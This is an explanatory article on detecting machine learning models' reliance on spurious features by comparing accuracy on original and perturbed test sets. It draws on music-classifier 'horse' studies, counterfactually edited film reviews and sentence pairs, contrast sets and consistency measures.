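# Diagnosing reliance on spurious features by comparing accuracy on original and perturbed test sets

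## What comparing two test scores is meant to show

A machine learning model can score well on a test without having learned the task the test is meant to measure. One way to check is to score the model on two test sets. The original set contains the standard items of a benchmark, which usually come from the same source as the training data. The perturbed set contains the same items, altered to break or remove a property that researchers suspect the model uses. The gap is the accuracy on the original set minus the accuracy on the perturbed set, in percentage points. Researchers usually conclude from a large gap that the model relied on the suspected property. They have made this comparison for programs that judge film reviews, label photographs, solve logic puzzles and grade chatbots' answers.

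The reasoning behind comparing two test scores goes back to Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof at the start of the twentieth century. Many people took his success as proof that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst kept the questions but changed how people asked them. Bob Sturm recounts in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* that Hans failed when he was blindfolded and when nobody knew the answer. Questioners bent forward slightly as they asked and straightened up at the right tap, and Hans started and stopped on that signal. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, instead describe the cue as facial expressions. As Sturm and Flexer (2023) point out in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, asking Hans more questions in the old way would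 not have settled whether he could calculate.

### Music programs as "horses"

Sturm, who works on music computing, applied the story to programs that label recordings by genre, rhythm or mood. Developers mostly judged these programs by how many of a dataset's labels they reproduced, which doesn't show how a program arrives at the labels. *The State of the Art Ten Years After a State of the Art* (Sturm, 2014) found this evaluation design in 91% of the experimental work on genre recognition. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), a message to fellow researchers, Sturm defined a "horse" as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat while "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics". He did not mean the word as an insult, since a horse may be good enough for some uses.

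Sturm's test in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014) was to filter recordings, changing the balance between their frequencies in ways that should not matter. Listeners could hear the difference but could still clearly recognize the genre. Sturm and Flexer report that he could use such filters to push a genre classifier's accuracy down to chance or up to 100%.

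Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, demonstrated the procedure on a simpler task, deciding whether a recording contains singing. They tested three systems on three music collections. To raise a system's score, they filtered the recordings it had got wrong, kept the filtered versions it now got right, and tried another filter on the rest. To lower the score, they filtered the recordings it had got right and kept the versions it now got wrong. Each filter lowered a random selection of 96 frequency bands by at most 20 decibels. A few rounds brought the systems' scores close to perfect or down to the level of guessing. In a listening test, 152 people heard 32 clips, half of them filtered, and recognised singing about 98% of the time, with no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered clips.

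A high score does not necessarily show any musical knowledge. If a system were detecting singing, filters that leave the singing clearly audible should barely change its answers in either direction. Gouyon and colleagues think their systems had probably learned some other property of the recordings that was correlated with singing in these collections and that the filters disturbed. They did not identify this property.

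The experiment also shows a risk in designing perturbed tests. The experimenters chose which recordings to filter again after seeing the system's answers, so they could keep pushing the score in one direction. Suppose a random filter turns one wrong answer in three into a right one, and the experimenter never refilters a recording the system got right. A system that starts at 85% then passes 99% within seven rounds without learning anything. The lowered score is just as artificial. Neither score estimates how the system would do on filtered music in general, and Gouyon and colleagues did not present them as estimates. They were asking whether the standard score is valid evidence that the system can detect singing.

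An ordinary comparison of two scores needs a perturbation that the researcher fixes in advance and applies to every item. For example, Sturm and Flexer slowed or sped up every recording in a test set of ballroom dances by the same factor, without changing the pitch, and the accuracy of all their rhythm classifiers changed with the tempo.

### Spurious and causal features

A spurious feature, also called a shortcut or a cue, is a property of the input that predicts the correct answer in the benchmark but does not determine it. A causal feature does determine the answer under the task's definition, so changing the feature can change the correct answer. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals and did not learn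 the signs of the disease.

Some spurious cues reflect real patterns in the world, and others result from how people collect data. Steinmann and colleagues illustrate both with a program that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. Water birds spend more time near water, so a watery background predicts the label even in a perfect sample. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the pictures of water birds also predicts the label, but only in that collection. Both cues are spurious because neither makes a bird a water bird. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the chosen task, however. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the causal feature and the bird's own traits would be spurious.

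Whether tempo is a spurious feature of the ballroom recordings depends on the task. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) studied a system that identified the correct dance for 190 of 206 test clips. Changing the tempo by at most 6% could make the system perfect or reduce it to chance, though here too Sturm chose the changes based on the system's answers. The clips came from a website that sells music for dance competitions, whose rules prescribe a narrow tempo range for each dance, such as 84 to 90 beats a minute for a waltz and 174 to 180 for a Viennese waltz. Tempo is therefore part of the definition if the task is to choose music fit for a competition, but it is a shortcut if the task is to learn rhythmic patterns, as the dataset's creators intended.

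Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, turn the distinction into a test for image classifiers. They use an image generator to change one property of a picture at a time. A feature is relevant to the task if some pair of images *x* and *x′* that differ only in that feature have different correct labels. It is irrelevant if no such pair exists. An irrelevant feature is spurious, in their terms, if for some pair the change moves the model's raw score *F* for the target class by more than a threshold:

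|*F*(*x′*) − *F*(*x*)| > *τ*

For a model that detects glasses, taking the glasses off is a relevant change. Altering the eyebrows or the sunlight is an irrelevant change, but it lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes made its answer wrong. A single pair of original and altered images is enough to meet Chen and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature, whereas an accuracy gap is an average over a whole test set. A model can therefore have a spurious feature by this definition and still show almost no gap.

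They concede that even their generator cannot separate features perfectly, so removing the glasses may also change the shading nearby. The shading would then be a confound, which is anything other than the suspected cue that the perturbation also changes, such as the item's difficulty or format. Most disputes about what a gap between the two scores means are about confounds. (Sturm uses "confound" for the cue itself.)

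### Shortcuts and ordinary overfitting

In textbook overfitting, a model fits its training items so closely that it does well on them and badly on new items from the same source. An ordinary held-out test detects this, but it doesn't detect overfitting to shortcuts. A shortcut cue predicts the answer throughout the source, so accuracy is high on both the training and held-out items and drops only on items where the cue no longer predicts the answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes shortcut features this way.

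Experiments by Hermann and colleagues also suggest why models learn such cues even when a more predictive feature is present. They built artificial data with two features, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so less often. When they scaled up the shortcut's signal enough, neural networks relied more on it than on the core feature. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Hermann and colleagues use the term availability for how easily a feature can be extracted.

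The comparison with an optimal classifier matters because the optimal reliance on the cue in their data was not zero. When a cue and a core feature are correlated, the best possible classifier makes some use of both. Relying on a cue may therefore be sensible for data like the training data, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the model's score as evidence of a more general skill.

### The four combinations of scores

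Each of the two scores can be low or high, which gives four combinations. Three of them have a usual reading.

| Original set | Perturbed set | Usual reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Underfitting | Wrong labels; a format that the model cannot handle |
| High | Low | Reliance on spurious features | Harder perturbed items; edits that changed the right answer; memorisation |
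| High | High | Use of causal features | A perturbation that left the cue in place |
| Low | High | None; suspect the test | Easier perturbed items; a new cue that the edits brought in |

An accuracy score is low or high only relative to a baseline. Guessing at random among the seven dances in Sturm's test gives about 14%, while answering "waltz" every time gives 25%, because a quarter of the clips are waltzes. On a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, guessing gives 50%.

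A model that underfits has failed to learn the task, so its accuracy is low on both test sets. The gap is then small only because a model already near chance has little accuracy to lose. Researchers working with logic puzzles have therefore built a memorisation score that requires both high accuracy on the original puzzles and a fall in accuracy on the altered ones.

Memorisation means answering from items or solution patterns stored during training. Like a shortcut, it can produce a high score on the original test set and a low score on the perturbed one, because an altered item no longer matches what the model has stored. Fresh, unaltered items from the same source help to tell the two apart. A shortcut still works on them because they contain the cue, but a stored answer to a particular item does not help with a new one.

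High scores on both test sets show only that the model does not rely on the cue that the perturbation changed. For example, Sturm shifted the pitch of the recordings given to his ballroom system by up to 16%, and its scores barely changed. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that the system used causal features, but much smaller changes in tempo severely reduced its scores.

Low accuracy on the original items and high accuracy on the altered ones has no comparable interpretation. The altered items may be shorter or clearer, or the editors may have introduced a new cue. Such a result is a reason to inspect the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

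### Three ways of altering a test item

The table is based on the assumption that a good model should keep its score, but that depends on whether the perturbation changes the correct answer. Gouyon and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. In an imaginary collection, half the recordings have singing and are loud, and the other half have no singing and are quiet. A system that uses only loudness scores 100%, and so does one that detects singing.

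A label-preserving perturbation changes the input in a way that should not change the correct answer. For example, the experimenter could turn the loud recordings down and the quiet ones up. This doesn't affect which recordings contain singing, so the singing detector still scores 100%, while the loudness system gets every item wrong. If the experimenter instead sets all the recordings to one volume, the loudness system gives the same answer every time and scores 50%. How far accuracy falls depends on whether the perturbation reverses the cue or only makes it useless.

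A label-changing perturbation is a small change that alters the correct answer. Here the experimenter would remove the voice from the recordings with singing and add one to the others, keeping the volume the same. The singing detector changes its answers to match and scores 100%. The loudness system repeats its old answers, all of which are now wrong. This failure shows that the model missed the causal feature, but not what it used instead.

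An information-removing perturbation deletes what a person would need to answer. Suppose the experimenter replaces each recording with noise of the same volume. Nobody could tell whether the original contained singing, so a model that detects singing can only guess, and its accuracy falls to 50%. The system that relies on loudness still matches the original labels every time. Here a sound model's accuracy should collapse, and retained accuracy is the warning sign, which is why studies that delete part of each sentence pair report retained performance. Retained accuracy proves that the remaining material is enough to get the answer, but not that the model relies on that material when given the whole item.

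Sturm ran an experiment close to this last kind on the ballroom system. He made 200 artificial recordings, each a burst of noise repeated at a steady rate, from 50 to 260 times a minute. They contained no instruments and no pattern of accents. The system still assigned dances to them, and did so confidently within certain ranges of speed. Several of those ranges matched the dance's tempo in the training data, or half or double that tempo. When Sturm stressed every third burst, which should suggest a waltz to a listener, the system did not strongly favour "waltz". The experiment cannot measure accuracy because the recordings had no correct label, but it gives more direct evidence that the system relies on tempo than the fall in accuracy did.

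Each kind of perturbation depends on a judgement about the correct answer, and someone has to check that judgement. Gouyon and colleagues used listeners to check theirs. They note that their filters would be unsuitable for a task that involved telling low-fidelity recordings from high-fidelity ones, because filtering could change the correct answer.

When each original item has its own altered versions, researchers can also report consistency, the share of originals that the model answers correctly along with all their variants. The two average accuracies alone don't determine consistency. A model that scores 90% on the originals and 58% on one variant of each could have a consistency anywhere from 48% to 58%, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same items.

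### A worked illustration

Steinmann and colleagues call the difference in performance between original and altered data a "coarse" way of detecting shortcuts. An illustration with invented numbers shows how coarse it is. Suppose that the cue alone decides the model's answer on a share *L* of the items. On the rest the model works from causal features and is right with probability *c*, its competence. The cue agrees with the correct label on a share *a* of the original items and on a share *b* of the perturbed ones. Then:

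original accuracy = *La* + (1 − *L*)*c*

perturbed accuracy = *Lb* + (1 − *L*)*c*

gap = *L*(*a* − *b*)

The comparison is attractive because the gap between the two scores does not depend on the model's competence. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, so that the cue points away from the correct answer on most perturbed items. The first three rows of the table follow from the formulas, while the fourth departs from them in one respect.

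| Model | *L* | *c* | Original | Perturbed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut user | 0.4 | 0.9 | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| Underfitted model | 0.1 | 0.55 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 8 points |
| Causal-feature user | 0 | 0.92 | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| No shortcut, harder perturbed items | 0 | 0.9, then 0.58 | 90% | 58% | 32 points |

For the shortcut user, the original score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.90. The cue and the model's competence are equally reliable on the original items, so the score would be 90% for any value of *L*, and the standard test cannot detect the shortcut. The perturbed score is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. On a task with two possible answers, the underfitted model scores close to chance on both sets, and its gap of 8 points is small mainly because it makes little use of the cue.

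The gap also depends on how thoroughly the perturbation disrupts the cue. If the perturbation only scrambles the cue, so that *b* is 0.5, the same shortcut-using model scores 74% and the gap halves to 16 points. If the researcher perturbs the wrong cue, *b* stays at 0.9, the gap is zero, and the model appears to use causal features. Gaps from perturbed sets built in different ways are therefore not comparable as measures of shortcut use.

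The formulas assume that the model is equally competent on both sets, but perturbed items may be longer or clumsier than the originals, or require an extra step. The model in the fourth row uses no shortcut, yet it scores 90% on the original items and 58% on the perturbed ones because the perturbed ones are harder. Shortcut use and harder items can also combine to produce these scores, as in a model with *L* = 0.2 whose competence falls from 0.9 to 0.7. As long as the perturbed items are no easier than the originals, and *a* and *b* are as stated, every value of *L* from 0 to 0.4 is compatible with the two scores, so they give an upper bound on shortcut use but no lower bound above zero.

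Telling the explanations apart takes further evidence. One option is to have people answer both sets, as Gouyon and colleagues did, but items that are equally easy for people may not be equally easy for a model. The researchers therefore also measured how well simple classifiers could tell test audio from training audio, before and after the filtering. The figures mostly changed little, but for one collection the figure was 0.39 after the score-lowering filters, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 in two trials without any. Gouyon and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers are weak.

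Another option needs no edited items. Ye and colleagues describe the practice of grouping test items by correct label and spurious attribute, then looking at the group with the worst result. In the illustration, the model that uses the shortcut would score 94% on original items where the cue points to the right answer and 54% on those where it points to a wrong one. The model without a shortcut would score 90% on both groups if they are equally hard. However, the cue points to a wrong answer on only one original item in ten, so a 200-item test has only 20 items for measuring accuracy in that group.

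## Film reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by people

Researchers who want to change the causal features of a text usually ask people to rewrite it, because no filter can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one and leave everything else alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit reviews and pairs of sentences to change the correct answer while altering as little else as possible. A model that relies on the unedited parts of the text should repeat its old answer on these label-changing perturbations.

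### How the editors worked

Kaushik and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb, and the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They left out the longest fifth and drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They hired editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Two editors received each review and were told to make only the few changes needed for the opposite label to be accurate, while keeping the text coherent. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They kept one approved revision per review, which left 2,440 pairs, 488 of them for testing.

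Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, reprints a short review from this data in both versions. They differ in these places:

| Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|
| "still amazed by how good this movie is" | "still annoyed by how bad this movie is" |
| "to think this could not happen" | "to think this could happen" |
| "really amazed by it" | "really annoyed by it" |
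| "Definitely see this" | "Don't see this" |

Both versions mention that the writer saw the film in the summer of 1990. Other editors changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, put quotation marks around words of praise to make them sarcastic, or described a fictional world as "supposed to be fantastic" instead of fantastic. When two editors revised the same review, they both changed, on average, only about a quarter of the places that either one changed. A revised review is therefore only one of many ways to reverse the original's sentiment.

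The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a program reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). Editors kept one sentence and rewrote the other to produce each of the two remaining labels. For example, with a premise about students in a lecture hall, changing "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field" turned entailment into contradiction. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers settled cases where the workers disagreed. About 9% of the data failed these checks.

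Some of the edited pairs still had doubtful labels. In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) showed a sample of them to new annotators, who did not see the original pairs. The majority chose the intended label for only 82.55% of the sample. A model that judged the pairs as these annotators did would therefore lose about 17 points of accuracy on the revised set. The original pairs have debatable labels too, so only part of that loss would appear in the gap between original and revised accuracy.

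### Failure in both directions

Kaushik and colleagues trained each type of model on the originals alone, the revisions alone, and the two combined, then tested each trained model on original and revised reviews. The linear model in the table, a support vector machine, adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. BERT is a neural network that had learned from a large amount of general text before they trained it on reviews.

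| Model | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear | 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Linear | Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 1,700 revisions | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT | Both (3,400) | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear model trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions. It had given positive weight to words such as "romantic" and "lives", and negative weight to "horror", "minutes" and "script". Editors had no reason to change these words, so a horror film's review still contained "horror" after an editor had made it favourable. These words therefore usually indicated the wrong label in the revisions.

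To measure how well the unedited text predicted the label, Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on what was left. The linear model scored 57.8% on intact original reviews, about 8 points better than guessing, even though the remaining text was compatible with either label, since the editors had left it in place. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

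The fall from 80% to 51% may have causes other than spurious words. A review that calls something "supposed to be fantastic" still contains "fantastic", and a model that ignores word order cannot account for the qualification. It then fails because it cannot use context, even though "fantastic" is a reasonable sign of praise. BERT, which uses context, lost only about 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest another reason for its smaller loss, that the spurious patterns may not have held in the larger body of text it was pretrained on.

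The results for models trained on revisions are harder to explain by spurious words in the originals alone. If editing had removed the spurious cues and kept the causal features, these models should have done well on originals. The linear model scored 91.2% on revisions and only 58.3% on originals, so the revised set must have regularities of its own.

Some of these are the old cues in reverse, such as "horror", which now tends to appear in favourable reviews. But reversing a cue doesn't make it more predictive, so it cannot explain why the linear model trained and tested on revisions scored 11 points higher than the one trained and tested on originals. That difference has to come from the editing itself. The words that editors most often inserted to make a review positive included "great", "best" and "amazing", and "bad" was among the most common insertions to make one negative.

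Models can also tell the original reviews from the rewritten ones, so the editors must have left some trace. BERT did this with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Schmaltz reached about 80% with a different classifier built on BERT. It correctly classified about 84% of the negative reviews and 75% of the positive ones, and it relied heavily on words that express strong feelings, especially negative ones.

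After training on 1,670 original sentence pairs, BERT scored 72.2% on original test pairs, 59.5% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. Guessing would score about 33%. When an editor rewrites only the premise, the hypothesis keeps any clue words it contains, and these still point to the old label. Training on more data from the same source, the full collection of about 500,000 pairs, raised the scores on originals and revised premises to 90.4% and 54.3%, but the gap between them grew from 32.5 to 36.1 points.

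Models trained on revised sentence pairs did not always fail on the originals. BERT trained on pairs with revised premises scored 66.3% on new pairs of the same kind and 50.6% on originals. When trained on pairs with revised hypotheses, it scored 71.9% on originals, almost the same as when it was trained on originals, though the revised training set had twice as many pairs.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that the creators of a dataset do the editing themselves, because they know best what it is meant to test. Gardner and colleagues observed that every dataset has systematic gaps, so a simple rule may fit all the items in it but fail on the kinds that are missing. Nobody can fill all the gaps, but researchers can test models on slightly changed versions of individual test items.

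Gardner and colleagues define a decision boundary as the division of all possible inputs into labels. The local decision boundary around an item *x* consists of every input *x′* within a small distance *ε* of it, together with its correct label *y′*:

{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*}

A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually chosen so that the correct label differs from that of *x*. There is no agreed formula for the distance *d* between two texts, so experts judge what counts as a small change.

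Researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets. For each one, people who knew the dataset well, usually its creators, edited test items to target the abilities it was meant to measure. They didn't see a model's answers while editing, so they could not select edits that fooled a particular model, whereas Sturm's filtering experiments selected changes in that way. Most edits took one to three minutes. For the film reviews, the experts revised the same 488 test items that the paid editors had. In one review, a viewer who had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" at the end became "extremely amused" and "quite happy".

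Gardner and colleagues measured both accuracy and consistency, which is how often a model gets the original and all its variants right. The table gives results for five of the ten datasets, each with one of the best models then available for the task.

| Dataset and task | Original | Contrast | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
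| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The consistency figures are not comparable across all the rows, because a model has more chances to fail when each original has more variants. BoolQ has almost five variants for each original, while IMDb has one.

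The film reviews also show how much a gap depends on the editor. With the full set of 19,000 original reviews for training, BERT's accuracy fell 4.9 points on the paid editors' revisions, from 93.2% to 88.3%. Gardner and colleagues used the same originals, training data and setup, and practically the same model, but its accuracy fell 9.6 points on the experts' revisions, from 93.8% to 84.2%.

Such a difference could arise because the revised items are harder, so researchers who had not written the items answered some of them. They scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on revised ones, so the revised reviews were probably not much harder, at least for people. On Quoref, where the reader has to work out whom a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop probably reflects harder questions.

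They ran this check on only four datasets and did not include DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage. The model's score fell furthest on DROP, from 79.9 to 54.2. The editors had added reasoning steps to some DROP questions, but these steps probably do not account for most of the fall. In a sample of 100 edited questions, the model scored highest on those with added steps (67.5) and lowest on those in which the order of events had changed (47.3).

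Gardner and colleagues caution that a high score on a contrast set cannot confirm that a model gets the local boundary right, because no editor can write every possible variant. They do think a contrast set can reveal that the model gets the boundary wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different consistency

Suppose a test has ten original items with one variant each, and two models both answer eight originals and six variants correctly. Their gap is 20 points in both cases, but their correct answers can fall on different pairs:

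| Model | Both right | Only original right | Only variant right | Neither right | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

Whenever model A gets a variant right, it also gets the original right. Model B gets two variants right but their originals wrong, which suggests that it often changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the edit, or fails to change it when it should.

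Consistency also depends on accuracy, because the number of correct answers limits how few or how many pairs a model can get entirely right. Johnson and Marasović (2023) therefore proposed relative consistency in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* It is the probability that the same number of correct answers, distributed at random over the pairs, would produce a consistency no higher than the model's.

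With *n* pairs and *a* correct answers in total, the number of complete pairs *c* cannot exceed *a*/2, rounded down, and cannot be less than *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative). The probability of each value is:

P(*c* | *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*)

Here C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*. The first factor counts the ways to choose the complete pairs. The second counts the ways to choose the pairs with one correct answer, and the power of two counts the ways to pick which half of each is correct. The denominator counts all the ways to place *a* correct answers among the 2*n* items. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities up to the model's own value of *c*.

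Both models in the example have 14 correct answers out of 20, a total that allows four to seven complete pairs. Of the 38,760 ways to place the answers, 13,440 give four complete pairs, 20,160 give five, 5,040 give six and 120 give seven. Model A's relative consistency is therefore 99.7% and model B's is 34.7%. The formula uses only the total number of correct answers, so it counts arrangements with seven complete pairs, even though a model with only six correct variants cannot have that many.

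A better model can have a lower relative consistency. Johnson and Marasović compare two hypothetical models on 100 pairs. The first has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and the second has 75% accuracy and 55% consistency. The second is more useful, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. They recommend using relative consistency alongside ordinary consistency to compare how strongly different training methods encourage consistent answers.

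They also recalculated some of the results on contrast sets. The grammar model had a consistency of 17.3%, and a model for ROPES, which tests whether readers can apply a passage about cause and effect to a new situation, had 17.6%. But relative consistency was close to zero for the grammar model and 97.8% for the ROPES model.

The grammar task explains the first figure. In "demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A model that always attaches the phrase to the same word gets one sentence of each pair right. If errors were independent, scores of 64.7% and 46.0% would give a consistency of about 30%. The actual consistency was 17.3%, which is evidence that the model was largely ignoring the edited words.

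A high relative consistency is weaker evidence because the formula assumes that all items are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false. If some pairs are hard in both versions and others are easy in both, correct answers will cluster in the easy pairs and raise consistency, whatever features the model uses.

### Training on the edits

Kaushik and colleagues also proposed training on the originals and revisions together as a remedy. Words like "horror" then appear equally often with both labels, so they no longer help a model predict the label. Models trained this way did well on both test sets, as the table of review scores shows. Researchers usually interpret this pattern as evidence that a model uses causal features, but even the linear model achieved it, with 83.7% and 87.3%, though it still could not take word order into account.

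Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that such training can go wrong because the model cannot distinguish causal features that editors leave unchanged from spurious ones. For example, suppose a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and an editor makes a true hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The words "two children" now appear in both a true and a false hypothesis, so the model can learn that the number of children is irrelevant. It may then fail to recognize that a hypothesis is false because it mentions three children.

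Joshi and He prove that, in a simplified linear model, editing only some of the causal features can be worse than editing none. Under their assumptions, this happens when the squared length of the edited features' average signal is less than about 77% of that for all the causal features.

They then tested the idea on the edited SNLI pairs by sorting the edits into types. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. But it did worse on edits that replaced single words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on edits that changed a negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%). Training on a broader type, the replacement of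 whole phrases, carried over better to most other types.

On MNLI, a separate collection of sentence pairs, RoBERTa scored 70.0% after training on the full mix of edits and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The editors had often used negation words to create contradictions, which strengthened an existing link between the two. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation word in the hypothesis but were not contradictions, training on the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

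Schmaltz examined whether the film-review models needed training data that paired each revision with its original. A classifier trained on 3,400 originals scored 88.7% on revised reviews. Replacing half of the training set with matched revisions raised the score to 96.5%, while using revisions of reviews that were not in the training set raised it to 95.7%, so pairing added less than a point. Pairing mattered more when revisions were a small part of a larger training set, where matched revisions raised the score by 6.4 points and unmatched ones by 2.3.

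Schmaltz attributes much of the gain to the distinctive language of the revisions. The comparison cannot fully separate this effect from the loss of spurious cues, because an unmatched revision also keeps cue words from the original review under the opposite label. Training on matched revisions raised accuracy on the experts' contrast set from 82.4% to 93.0%, so the benefit was not confined to the paid editors' style, although the experts had edited the same reviews. On Twitter messages, the same training lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 64.2%, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had found an improvement with their own BERT model.

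Chen, Gao and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, write the edits instead, and used a second model to filter them. These edits were much more varied than the human ones. A model trained on 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs answered both the original and the edit correctly in 59.1% of the human-edited cases. Adding the human edits to its training raised this to 63.6%, while training only on 75,000 examples from the GPT-3 procedure gave 66.5%. On two test sets whose edits GPT-3 had also written, training on the GPT-3 examples gained 12.0 and 9.0 points over ordinary training, compared with 7.4 on the human edits. The gains may be larger on these sets partly because the model was trained on GPT-3's style of editing.

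### Scores of later language models

These experiments used small models trained for one task, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. General-purpose language models can answer the same items without task-specific training. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-4 scored 90% on both the SNLI data with revised premises and the data with revised hypotheses, while GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 75% respectively. Each figure is a single accuracy, so it can't be used to calculate the gap between original and revised items. The revised data has also been public since 2019, and a model that had memorised both versions of an item would show no gap.

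Contrast sets have become a standard robustness test. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which translates the requirements of the EU's AI Act into benchmarks, uses the IMDb and BoolQ contrast sets to check whether a language model responds to small but crucial changes in a text. Language models now write such edits too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a model to change the premise as little as possible to reach a given label, while leaving the hypothesis alone. The paid editors received nearly the same instruction.

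More recent results on reworded logic problems show that models can still have high accuracy but low consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped each problem with its rewordings into a family. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the basic problems correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4-mini on only 60.3%. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step, reached 96.9%. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Most of GPT-5.4's remaining failures were on problems about quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Without those problems, and with reasoning turned on, its consistency was 97.7%.

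## Sentence inference with the clue words controlled or removed

Kaushik and colleagues' editors changed only part of each sentence pair, and BERT often repeated its old answer when the clue words stayed in place. Other researchers have manipulated the clue words directly, either by building pairs in which they point to the wrong label or by deleting whole classes of words. The task is again natural language inference, where each pair is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Most of these experiments use MNLI, a collection of roughly 400,000 pairs from several kinds of writing.

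### Clues left by the people who wrote the sentences

The creators of SNLI and MNLI showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers often wrote contradictions by negating something, entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, and neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or cause. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset.

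Some of these associations are almost perfect. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used an MNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 were entailments containing a negation word such as "never".

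Gururangan and colleagues measured how well these clues predict the label by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. A person could only guess the label without the premise. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues then labelled the items that this classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and tested three of the best models of the time on both groups. The strongest scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the scores on the hard items are far above guessing, so the model was probably using the premise as well.

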